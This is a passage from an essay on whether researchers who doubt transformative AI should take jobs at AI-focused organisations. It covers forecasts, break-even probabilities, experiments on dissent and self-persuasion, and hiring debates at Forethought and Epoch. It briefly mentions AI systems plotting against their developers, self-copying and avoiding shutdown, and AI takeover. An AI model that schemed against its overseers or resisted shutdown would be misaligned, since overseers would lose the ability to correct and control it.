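One reader asked whether Patel had "a real job", because the reader used AI at work every day and saw nothing transformative. Patel agreed with much of this, saying that current models are worse than people at almost everything and that the one that can solve Millennium Prize problems can't edit Patel's videos. But Patel thinks AI only needs to get good at AI research to become good at other jobs soon afterwards. Using AI at work therefore gives a doubter good evidence of how useful it is today, but much weaker evidence of how useful it will be in 2030.

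Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that AI improves quickly only where people can measure success, and that turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't game is most of the work. Patel replied that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. This is a fair answer to the claim that nothing can be measured, but it doesn't show that a model which does well on those measures will also be able to run a hospital, so a doubter can accept it and still share Wu's view of such tasks.

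Erdil has a narrower doubt, that there is too little evidence that the feedback loop would continue for long without many more chips. The newest evidence is about how the loop starts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. They all now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, there will be AI in 2027 that a company would choose over the world's best human research team. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there is a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within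 a year.

A speed-up of 1.7 times is far more than most people expected by now, but ten years of progress in six months would be a speed-up of 20 times. Erdil asks whether anything would stop the loop before it gets from 1.7 to 20. If the speed-up reached 4 or 5 times without a matching increase in chips, his main reason for doubt would be much weaker.

Faster research might still not transform the economy quickly. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical developments in AI research. The design is useful to doubters because it separates faster research from its economic effects, but 18 people are too few to settle the question.

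Data on AI adoption support both sides. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%, which is higher than forecast but still leaves more than 94% of tasks without AI assistance.

AI is further behind on physical work. The panel's definition of AGI excludes such work, so AGI could arrive while people still did all the building and nursing. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Someone who thinks robots will take decades has reason to expect a slower transformation, but AI could still be transformative without robots if it greatly sped up science.

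### Which doubters should take the bet

These forecasts can go into the break-even formula. The columns below use five thresholds from the malaria example. The rows are real forecasts, except the last, which is a hypothetical one for someone more doubtful.

| Credence | 9.5%: well suited | 13.6%: AI project harmful if not needed | 22%: less suited | 26%: outstanding at malaria research | 42%: rough estimate corrected |
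|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, within 3 years: 10% | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Erdil, explosion within 3 years: 10–20% | Yes | Depends | No | No | No |
| Panel experts, AGI by 2039: about 20% | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Panel experts, level 9 or above by 2040: 35% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Erdil, full automation by 2040: 50% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firmer doubter: 5% | No | No | No | No | No |

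All the published forecasts pass the lowest threshold. For a firmer doubter who puts the chance of transformative AI at 5%, the AI project is worth 5 units and malaria research 9.75, so that person should stay with malaria research.

Erdil passes every test with one of his forecasts and only one or two with the other. A three-year forecast suits work on today's models, and a forecast for 2040 suits founding a research field. The probability and the estimate of the work's value must also refer to the same event. Someone who uses the 20% from the AGI question has to estimate what their project would achieve if AGI arrived, which may be much less than it would achieve if AI were about to take over.

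Narayanan and Kapoor have not estimated the probability of transformative AI. A reader who shares their view could fall anywhere in the table, depending on how confident the reader is in that view.

Researchers also can't tell from a date how much their work matters. Patel noted that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a plan, although Erdil thinks an early explosion unlikely and Kokotajlo thinks it likely. Under the formula, the well-suited researcher should choose the AI project whether the probability is 15% or 50%, which explains how the two can agree. If the project would do only a tenth as much good when needed, neither probability would be high enough to justify choosing it. A researcher who has spent a month refining a date might have learned more by finding out whether anyone would use their work.

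### How far to move towards other forecasters

A firm doubter knows that many informed people disagree. Ord argues that this disagreement should lead everyone to hold a wide range of dates for transformative AI. Someone who keeps a narrow range must think a peer is very unlikely to see things more clearly, when by definition a peer does so about half the time. Ord thinks that simply mixing the distributions of three experts who disagree would be a reasonable approach.

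The panel's data support him on how wide the uncertainty is. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Someone who adopts one expert's forecast therefore leaves out about half of that variation.

Deferring slightly to someone else can change a doubter's decision. Suppose a doubter with a credence of 5% takes a weighted average with someone at 50%. Giving the other person a weight of 10% is enough to reach the 9.5% threshold. If the other person is at 20%, the weight has to be 30%. Many forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives more influence to probabilities near zero and raises the two weights to about 24% and 44%.

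Ten forecasters who agree may deserve much less than ten times the weight of one if they did not reach their views independently. For example, when all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts to 2027, they were responding largely to the same estimate by METR.

The record is a better reason for doubters to raise their estimates. Suppose a doubter who gives transformative AI by 2040 a 5% chance decides that the surprises of the past 18 months were three times as likely if it is coming by then as if it is not. Their odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, or 13.6%, and they should now take the original bet. An increase this large fits someone who doubted because they expected progress in capabilities to stall. Someone who doubted only that the economy would change quickly should raise their estimate much less.

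Doubters can also defer to experts on one step and not on another. Suppose an economist gives a 30% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2035, a 30% chance that this would lead to much more capable AI, and a 50% chance that such AI would transform the economy by 2040. Multiplied together, these give 4.5%. The economist knows little about AI research, and might accept AI researchers' estimate of 70% for the first step. With the other two figures unchanged, the result is 10.5%, just enough for the bet. The economist has less reason to defer to AI researchers on the last step, since they are not experts on how firms adopt new technology.

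Doubters may soon be able to consult AI forecasters too. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Alexander lists conditional questions, about how one event would change the chance of another, among the remaining challenges. The doubter's most important question, how much their work would change the outcome if transformative AI came, is of this kind.

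## Experiments: what doubters add to a group, and what arguing a side does to belief

An organisation that expects transformative AI can tell a member of staff to object to its plans instead of hiring a doubter. It has less reason to seek out doubters if an assigned critic does as much good as a sincere one, or if the job soon turns doubters into believers. Researchers have run experiments on both questions, though hardly any of the experiments were about AI.

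### Sincere and assigned dissent

In 1587 the Catholic Church began appointing a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Business schools have since taught managers to give a colleague the same role before a big decision. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth had long doubted that the technique works, and in 1998 Nemeth and three graduate students at Berkeley began to test it. Nemeth describes the experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

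Four people sat at a table behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, and every participant wanted a low award of under $150,000. The experimenters had secretly written all the messages on their screens. Each participant saw two of the others agree with them. In one version, the third person agreed too. In another, the third person sincerely argued for a high award. In the last, the third person made exactly the same arguments, but because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

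Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, not counting paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons for the view they already held, although the technique is supposed to make people consider the other side.

The devil's advocate may have failed because nobody knew what that person really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this with groups of four who discussed a management problem for eight rounds. An accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every group. In some groups the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. In the others the accomplice played devil's advocate, and the participants knew that the accomplice privately disagreed with the objections,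 knew that the accomplice agreed with them, or didn't know either way. Afterwards everyone suggested as many solutions as they could.

Participants who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the three devil's advocates. The devil's advocate's own belief made no difference. Even an advocate known to hold the position had less effect than the sincere dissenter once the experimenter had asked them to argue it. Nemeth suspects that people engage less with a role-player because they have no hope of changing the role-player's mind.

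If an organisation makes a doubter its official sceptic, colleagues may hear every objection as part of the job. A doubter in an ordinary research post, who objects when they disagree, is closer to the sincere dissenter in the experiment.

Nemeth's account gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the differences. The experiments measured thoughts and suggested solutions, not the quality of decisions, and an injury award has no correct answer to check against. Nemeth thinks dissent helps even when the dissenter is wrong, because it makes other people think more widely. That is plausible, but a group that thinks widely can still choose badly.

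Giving both kinds of critic the same script was the right way to isolate the effect of sincerity, but it also removed what may be a real doubter's main advantage, better objections. According to earlier research reviewed in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people who play devil's advocate can struggle to argue for things they don't believe, and their objections can be superficial. A believer who has to explain why AI might not transform the economy will probably repeat the objections they already know how to answer.

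Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, used no script and studied 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, in groups of three. In some groups all three members had favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one member had favoured a different option from the other two. Only some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. They examined whether the groups mainly sought information that supported the option they preferred.

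Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. The groups' confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because people who feel less sure of their choice are more willing to look for reasons against it. The 201 participants formed only 67 groups, or about 17 for each of the four combinations if the researchers divided them evenly. A fairer search for information can help a group decide better but doesn't guarantee it.

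A devil's advocate can still help. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams worked on problems they could solve only by pooling what their members separately knew. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that simply talked, but their members got on worse, which could make the decision harder to carry out. Real and assigned dissent may work best together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) tested whether groups of three would keep backing a losing option over a series of decisions about how to divide money between two options. Groups did so less when their members had disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate.

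An organisation made up entirely of believers would therefore probably gain something from an assigned critic, but less than from someone who actually doubts. An organisation that already has a few doubters might still occasionally ask someone, not necessarily a doubter, to argue against its plans.

It could also give the role to an AI system, which wouldn't risk friendships at work by objecting. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Chiang and colleagues added a language model as devil's advocate to teams that were predicting risks. The teams made better decisions under some conditions. This is probably the easiest way to get more objections, though Nemeth's results suggest that people may take them less seriously than a colleague's.

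These groups were very small and lasted a few hours at most. One dissenter is hard to ignore in a group of three or four, but not on a staff of thirty. The participants also didn't have to work with the dissenter for years afterwards. Evidence from real companies is much less clear. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), a meta-analysis of 78 articles, notes that four decades of research had not produced consistent findings about disagreement over strategy. A doubter at an AI organisation would disagree with its strategy, so this research is more relevant than an experiment with mock injury awards.

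Some of the inconsistency may come from how colleagues treat the dissenter. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* found that dissent can do more for a group's thinking when the group accepts the people who dissent. A group that hires a doubter but leaves them out of conversations might get their arguments without thinking any better as a result.

### What arguing a side does to belief

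If years of work on transformative AI lead a doubter to expect it, the organisation loses a sincere dissenter. The doubter also loses the low credence they used to decide which projects were worth doing.

Watching people at work makes it hard to tell whether arguing for a position leads them to believe it, because most people who argue for a position chose to do so. Staff at AI organisations who expect transformative AI may have expected it before they applied. Competitive debating avoids this problem because the organisers assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) used this random assignment in *Self-Persuasion* to measure whether people come to believe what they have to argue.

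The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. In each round, the debaters learned the motion and their side, then had 15 minutes to prepare without research. They answered questions just before the debate and again just after, about an hour later. One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. For that motion, the researchers asked how likely it was that over 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel.

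The debaters also estimated the chance that the side supporting the motion would win at least half of the other debates on it. They could win money for accurate estimates, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. They then divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The table shows how far apart the two sides were.

| What debaters reported | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
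|---|---|---|
| Probability that facts helpful to the motion are true | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Probability that the motion's side wins elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donation to the motion's side, on a nine-step scale | 0.1 steps | 0.2 steps |

At the start of the tournament, before anyone had a side, the two groups' factual beliefs were the same. Fifteen minutes of preparation were enough to make them differ. Of the six differences in the table, only the one in donations before the debate was too small to distinguish from chance.

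Hearing the other side's best arguments for an hour did not bring the debaters' views back together. The fall in the first row and the rise in the second could both be due to chance, and part of the rise occurs because the researchers asked the second question after the debate only at the online tournaments, where the gap was already 6.9 points beforehand. The debaters had listened, since they could name more arguments for the other side after the debate than before. When the researchers repeated their original factual questions on the second day of the online tournaments, the effect was still about 80% as large as it had been right after the debates, even though the debaters had since argued about at least one unrelated subject.

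The gap in factual beliefs was 10 points among debaters with less than the typical number of years in debating, and about 4 among the rest. But the more experienced debaters were just as overconfident about their side's chances. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect on either measure, so the debaters were probably not just reporting beliefs that suited them.

The judges at the online tournaments knew that arguing a side changes what people believe. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked them to predict the gap in factual beliefs, they guessed 10.5 points, and the actual gap at those tournaments was 7.8. So a community can be well aware of this effect and still be subject to it.

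### How far a doubter might drift

The effect is real but modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation on the first two measures. If both sides moved equally, each moved about 3.6 points. That would take someone from 50% to 53.6%, raising their odds by about 16%. The same increase in odds would raise a doubter's credence in transformative AI from 10% to 11.4%, which would hardly ever change what they should do.

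But suppose a doubter drifts by this much every year. After ten years, their credence would be about 32% without their learning anything. They would then support the AI pause campaign discussed earlier, which had a break-even probability of 24%. They could probably also give good reasons for their new view, because they would have spent ten years collecting them.

Nobody knows whether the drift accumulates like this. It might level off after a month, or the doubter might learn to correct for it. The effect could be much larger for an employee, who may argue for the same thing for years, than for the debaters, who got a new subject and a new random side in each round. But the debaters had 15 minutes to think about subjects on which many had no settled opinion. A researcher who has doubted transformative AI for years, and has written down why, should be harder to persuade.

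The risk also depends on the doubter's job. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters, who have to persuade, changed their minds partly because they put more effort into finding arguments for their own side and then failed to allow for this. So the experiment is more worrying for doubters in advocacy than for researchers, who can keep to conditional statements.

It also suggests a remedy. Before the debates, left-leaning and right-leaning debaters disagreed about the facts along political lines. The gap between them fell from 4.6 points to 1.4 during the debate, although the gap between the assigned sides remained. The researchers' explanation is that many debaters were arguing against their own politics, so the debate did not reinforce them. A doubter who spends most of the year writing about a transformed world could therefore set aside some weeks to make the best case that AI will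 be ordinary. Listening to other people make that case may not be enough, since listening did not help the debaters.

Organisations may not want to prevent the drift. Judges gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side. If the same is true of writing and fundraising, a doubter who comes to believe in transformative AI will seem to be getting better at the job.

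### Money

Pay might also change what people believe. Schwardmann and colleagues compare their results with those of earlier laboratory experiments, some of which paid people to take a side. In one, by Chen and Gesche, people who earned a commission for recommending a particular investment talked themselves into it, and were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves, at their own expense. In another, Babcock and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate a settlement in a mock lawsuit. Pairs who learned which side they were on before reading the evidence ended up about $26,000 further apart on what a fair settlement would be than pairs who learned it afterwards.

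The second result gives a doubter reason to study the arguments about transformative AI and settle on a credence before applying for the job. But the laboratory figures are probably too high. When other researchers repeated the lawsuit experiment, the average effect was about half the original size. Across three outcomes, the average effect on debaters was about a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may have favoured striking results and experimenters may have picked topics that divide people easily.

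More money doesn't always mean more drift. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith asked people to tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, people who got $1 for this later rated the task 1.8 points higher than people who got nothing, while people who got $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to say it, while people who got $1 needed another reason and decided that the task wasn't so bad. If careers work the same way, a doubter who took a large pay cut to work on AI may be at more risk of drift than one who is there for the salary. But a comparison of 40 people is weak evidence for this, and the commission experiment suggests that being paid to recommend something can itself cause the bias.

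AI organisations also rarely pay anyone per conclusion. The more realistic worry is that a researcher's next grant, promotion and circle of friends depend on transformative AI continuing to seem likely. No experiment has randomly assigned people to such a career.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* is the closest thing to a test with AI as its subject. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject. The worried group were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

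The participants read background material, wrote to each other, met on video calls and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning roughly human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
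|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% |

The worried group's figure fell by a fifth, but many participants said the arguments they had heard were not why they changed their estimates. No comparison group made the same forecasts without the discussions, so the project can't show how much of the change the discussions caused.

The sceptics expected powerful AI about as strongly as the worried group did. They gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. But they doubted that a catastrophe would follow this century, which matters for the bet because many AI projects are worthwhile only if there is a catastrophe to prevent. By the break-even formula, such a project has to gain more than four times what it gives up for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe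 at 20%, and more than 830 times for someone who puts it at 0.12%. Even the higher ratio may still be achievable, since 0.12% of the world's population is nearly 10 million people, and many of the sceptics themselves considered their estimates worryingly high.

The Institute found moderate evidence that misunderstanding and lack of effort were not what kept the two groups so far apart, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also did not disagree mainly about the next few years. Participants searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, and the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics tended to discount theoretical arguments but said that a demonstration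 would move them.

Most of the disagreement was about the longer run. The worried group's median forecast was that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the world in 2045, while the sceptics' median was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group saw a 40% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, through extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

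An earlier and longer tournament had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views. Academics who have tried adversarial collaboration in other fields report more movement. In a survey, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. These figures are self-reported. Some participants described a better understanding of when each theory holds, which is useful even if nobody gives up their theory.

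An organisation that hires a doubter should not expect the argument to end in agreement. It might still get a clear list of what people disagree about and what evidence would change their minds, as the Institute's participants did. Nobody knows whether this made anyone's forecasts more accurate. Most of the shorter-term questions will resolve in 2030, but the Institute says it will still be unclear how much a good record up to then should count in judging forecasts for 2100.

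The sceptics' figures are reassuring for a doubter who fears being converted. The sceptics spent about two working weeks on the case for AI risk and moved by 0.02 percentage points, while the debaters moved after a quarter of an hour. The most likely reason is that nobody told the sceptics to argue for the other side. But the Institute had chosen them because they were sceptics and put them in a group of sceptics, which may have given them a position to defend. They also went back to their own lives after eight weeks, whereas a doubter who joins an AI organisation will work with believers and may report to one.

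Another of the Institute's findings suggests that a doubter who changes jobs could be influenced more by their new peers than by the arguments. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

A commenter on the Institute's summary thought that the people who work on AI safety also had more reason to hold on to their views, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by going from 0.1% to 2%. The commenter took the sceptics' refusal to move as a strong sign that the case for high risk was weak, but this goes too far, because the superforecasters had reputations for careful forecasting to protect and might have found it embarrassing to adopt a dramatic view. The point about motives still applies to anyone who takes a job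 in AI safety. Even a doubter who starts with no stake in believing in transformative AI will have one after a few years in the field.

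## Case reports: how organisations have hired people who doubt

### Forethought's argument with itself

When Forethought advertised for researchers in October 2025, it had nine staff, six of them researchers. Several staff thought their views were too similar. In a post about the jobs, Lizka Vaintrob wished, among other things, that Forethought had a wider range of worldviews. In the comments, a research fellow who had joined six weeks earlier worried that Forethought was "a bit of an echo chamber" and hoped that people who disagreed with its consensus would apply. A third member of staff most wanted to hire researchers who had thought deeply about AI and believed Forethought was getting it wrong.

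They didn't all want the same kind of disagreement. Vaintrob's complaint was more about concepts than forecasts. Vaintrob thought that much of Forethought's work relied on the ideas of a small group of AI safety researchers, and that even words like "alignment" and "an AI" could bring in unexamined assumptions. For example, some researchers propose making deals with AI systems that might be plotting against their developers. These proposals depend on substantial assumptions about what those systems will be like, perhaps including that there will be a single lasting entity to make the deal with.

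In a reply that also appears in *All of Lizka's Comments + Replies*, Forethought's director, Max Dalton, agreed that most of the team had views similar to that group's, but thought they had mostly not formed them by deferring to it. If Dalton was right, their agreement is better evidence for those views than if they had borrowed them.

The argument about doubters began with a commenter, OscarD, who agreed with about 80% of what Vaintrob had written. OscarD expected that hiring Narayanan and Kapoor, or anyone whose basic assumptions were equally different, would be "pretty frustrating and unproductive", but thought it might be great to have them for a week or so to find out exactly where they disagreed. In OscarD's view, permanent colleagues should share some basic views, including that superintelligence is possible and likely to come this century, and could then usefully disagree about dates,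 dangers and methods.

This would let in a doubter who expects superintelligence in 2080, too late for their work to matter, but keep out someone who gives it a 10% chance this century, even if that person would do the research equally well.

Vaintrob agreed that constantly reopening basic questions would be frustrating, and wanted people who would try an unfamiliar way of thinking and drop it if it didn't help. Vaintrob considered few things fully out of scope, but one was projects that assume AI won't change the world much. Vaintrob then made the remark about treating the work as a bet. So researchers could doubt transformative AI as much as they liked, as long as their projects didn't assume it away.

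Vaintrob also wanted Forethought to be able to find out if AI was not a big deal, and to change its mission accordingly. That seems hard to do if nobody can work on that assumption for longer than a visit. Will MacAskill, one of Forethought's founders, disagreed with the limit. He said that someone who strongly believed AI wouldn't change the world much would need a particular reason to work at Forethought, but might have one, such as wanting to study how to govern outer space, or to write up their reasons for doubt and answer the counterarguments. Writing up those doubts may be the project most likely to show Forethought that its mission is a mistake.

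Part of the disagreement came from the label "normal technology". Vaintrob admitted to not really remembering what the view was. A commenter, Tax Geek, replied that it doesn't require a strong belief that AI won't change the world much, and thought its emphasis on how people deploy AI fitted well with something MacAskill had recently written. Tax Geek was right about the view, since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that they expect transformative economic and social effects over decades. An employer who asks candidates what they expect to happen, and by when, is less likely to reject someone because of a label.

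Another commenter, who wrote as someone involved in Forethought's hiring, had made a shortlist of people they would be very excited about, including someone who "just doesn't buy at all" that AI will cause an intelligence explosion or explosive economic growth. The commenter thought many others would fit badly, such as academics who mainly want to publish in journals, or people who work only on alignment and would get more out of another organisation. Those people might well expect transformative AI, but would fit badly because of what they want to work on.

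People said all of this while trying to attract applicants, so they had a reason to sound open-minded. In the advertisement itself, *(Senior) Research Fellow*, Forethought asked applicants to care about questions raised by rapid AI progress, but did not ask them to think such progress likely. It told them to expect frequent disagreement with colleagues. It also offered visiting posts of 3 to 12 months, which would give a doubter much more time than OscarD's week.

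Forethought's 2026 page for applicants, *Careers*, similarly says that Forethought has no house views and that staff may publish things their colleagues strongly disagree with. Researchers can pursue their own agendas, including finding out where Forethought's existing work is wrong, as long as they focus on helping with the transition to "a post-superintelligence society". A doubter who takes the bet can meet that condition, though it might be harder for the person MacAskill had in mind, who wants to explain why no such transition is coming.

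People in an organisation can also disagree about a lot without any of them doubting that transformative AI will come. MacAskill worried that outsiders would think they had to share his worldview to join, and listed subjects the team disagreed on, including the risk of an AI takeover, whether to pause AI development, whether AIs should have rights and which research can wait. Most of these questions are pressing only if AI becomes very powerful.

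A doubter who gets the job may also find it hard to stay different from everyone else there. Vaintrob, who wanted a wider range of views than most colleagues did, reported feeling drawn towards projects they would approve of, and sometimes resisting this with Dalton's help. That is one person's account, but a newcomer with less standing would probably feel this pull more strongly.

### Whether the team gains

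The commenter with the shortlist suggested judging any candidate by whether the person and the team would be worth much more together than apart. This can happen because they improve each other's work, or because the person can't do their most valuable work in any other job open to them.

Suppose the six researchers do 100 units of good a year and a doubter does 10 in their present job. At Forethought, the doubter's own work would be worth 12 units, and their criticism would add 5% to the value of the others' work. The total would be 117 units, compared with 110 if the doubter stayed away. But if arguments about whether AI will matter take up half a day of everyone's week, the team loses 10 units and the total falls to 107, so the doubter would do more good in their present job.

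A week's visit might bring half that improvement, or 2.5 units. If it took up a fifth of the team's time that week, the net gain would be about 2 units after also subtracting the visitor's lost week. On these invented figures, a permanent job is best if the doubter can usually leave the basic question alone, and otherwise a visit is best. OscarD and the commenter with the shortlist may have been imagining different kinds of doubter.

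The organisation and the doubter will also value the same work differently. In the original malaria example, a doubter who gives transformative AI a 10% chance values the AI project at 10 units and malaria research at 9.5. An organisation that gives it a 70% chance values the AI project at 70. Both will want to sign the contract, but the doubter will want to leave if their estimate falls to 9%. A colleague who starts at 70% could lose most of their confidence and still want to stay.

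Employers reasonably worry that a doubter will leave, but a low credence is a poor measure of that risk. A candidate who puts the probability of transformative AI at 5% and has a break-even probability of 1% is less likely to leave than one who puts it at 10% and has a break-even probability of 9.5%. The employer can ask what would make the candidate quit.

### Three people leave Epoch AI

Epoch AI measures and forecasts AI progress. Open Philanthropy had given it $9 million, according to a commenter on the EA Forum. In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch to found Mechanize, which provides training data to help AI do people's jobs. In early 2025 one of the three thought AGI was 30 to 40 years away.

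In *casebash's shortform*, Chris Leong accepted that a forecasting group needs staff with varied views to counter bias, and needs other people to share information with it freely. But Leong argued that this works only if the staff who are less worried about AI don't use what they learn to make money by speeding it up. Leong thought that the three had damaged trust throughout the field and made Epoch harder to fund, because a funder would now have to weigh the company against the value of Epoch's research.

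Leong concluded that employers should consider what a person may do after leaving, since people keep the knowledge and influence they gain from a job. Leong did not quite demand shared beliefs, and would still want to empower someone with opposite views as long as they were diligent, honest, wise and responsible.

One critic replied that a group which hired only people committed to early AGI could not forecast AGI well, because its forecasts would reflect the views it had hired for. Leong had not proposed hiring this way, but the critic argued that Epoch still had to choose. It could accept that people with different views will have different ideas about what is ethical, including the idea that a company which automates work is good for the world, or it could hire only people who expect early and dangerous AI, which would bias its forecasts.

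A third commenter pointed out that some people fit neither group, because they may expect AGI late but think it dangerous whenever it comes. This commenter was very unsure about dates and thought the risk of an existential catastrophe was low, but no lower than about 1 in 1,000, which they still considered very bad. Such people could forecast alongside believers and would have their own reasons not to speed AI up. The commenter still thought the critic had found a real tension, but said worried funders weren't being dogmatic, because projects presented as reducing risk had often ended up advancing AI.

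We can't tell from three departures from one organisation how often doubters do this. We would need to count the doubters who worked at such places and left for something harmless, and compare doubters with believers. People who expect AI to be enormously powerful have also founded AI companies, and may have a stronger motive to do so.

### What the founders believed

Matthew Barnett answered some of the criticism when Mechanize turned to automating software engineering. He thought a "software singularity", in which AI improves itself ever faster, was unlikely. On that view, automating software engineering matters mostly because programmers earn a large and growing share of white-collar wages. Leong asked whether a singularity was unlikely enough to "bet the house on it".

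Leong's question is fair to ask any doubter, and it uses the arithmetic of the conditional bet. If someone gives such a singularity a 5% chance, a project that speeds it up is a mistake when the harm the project would do if the singularity came is more than 19 times the good it would do if the singularity didn't come.

However, Barnett's case didn't depend on the 5%. Barnett would not have thought the work bad in expectation even if a software singularity were likely. Barnett thought faster AI would bring medical, technological and economic benefits sooner to people alive today, and saw no predictable long-term harm large enough to outweigh them.

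So if Epoch had screened its staff by asking when they expected transformative AI, it would have asked the wrong question. Someone who expected it in 2030 and shared Barnett's view of the benefits could have founded the same company sooner. An interviewer would have had to ask whether the candidate thought speeding up AI was good. Barnett reports having explained that opinion at length on the forum and elsewhere.

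Money may have mattered as well. Leong suspected that it can lead people to overlook better options while they sincerely believe they have other reasons for their choice, but did not claim to know that this had happened at Mechanize. Another commenter argued more generally that if optimists about AI can easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic, their views will be less reliable even if they are honest. The same is true of believers whose salaries come from funders worried about AI, so an organisation can't avoid the problem by hiring from only one side.

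### Rules about conduct

Leong replied to the critic that an employer could welcome a range of beliefs while being strict about a few actions. Leong had ChatGPT write the explanation and fully endorsed it. Researchers could think AGI distant or the risks exaggerated, as long as they accepted that some later moves, such as founding a company that speeds up AI, would betray the organisation's purpose. The comparison was with journalism, where colleagues with opposed politics agree not to take bribes from the people they write about.

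The critic replied that few people would sign a contract forbidding them to found an AI company, and that such a contract was probably illegal. The critic also argued that an informal norm would do no better, because it would stop nobody if it were weak and put off anyone who disagreed with it if it were strong. The text Leong endorsed had already acknowledged that courts in many places may not enforce non-compete agreements, and that the people willing to accept such a rule might mostly be those who already fear AI.

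The size of that bias would depend on who refuses. Suppose ten forecasters apply for jobs, and they put the probability of transformative AI by some date at 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

| Whom the group hires | Number hired | Average credence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 | 34.5% |
| Only people at 40% or above | 4 | 62.5% |
| Everyone who accepts the rule about conduct | 7 | 44.3% |

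The last row assumes that all five applicants at 30% or above accept the rule, but only two of the other five do, one at 10% and one at 20%. The rule then raises the average forecast by about 10 points, while screening by belief raises it by 28. The critic was right that a rule about conduct can bias a forecast, but it may add much less bias than screening by belief. A group that knows who refused can also ask them for forecasts and include those in the average.

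A narrower rule would lose fewer applicants. Staff could promise to protect confidential information and to tell their employer when they start discussing a job or investment that conflicts with their research. A person can accept both without thinking AI is dangerous. Neither promise would have prevented the founding of Mechanize, since anyone can use Epoch's published research and the founders would still have had their skills. But colleagues would at least know about such a conflict when deciding what to share.

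Leong later suggested founding a competitor to Epoch that people could trust with sensitive findings about where AI is heading. Its staff could hold different views as long as they had "a proper sense of responsibility". Someone from Epoch replied that seven organisations, including METR and Forethought, already did overlapping work, and that more would be welcome. Readers could compare forecasts from several groups with different staff, so it would matter less whether any one group had the perfect mix of opinions.

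### Paying critics instead

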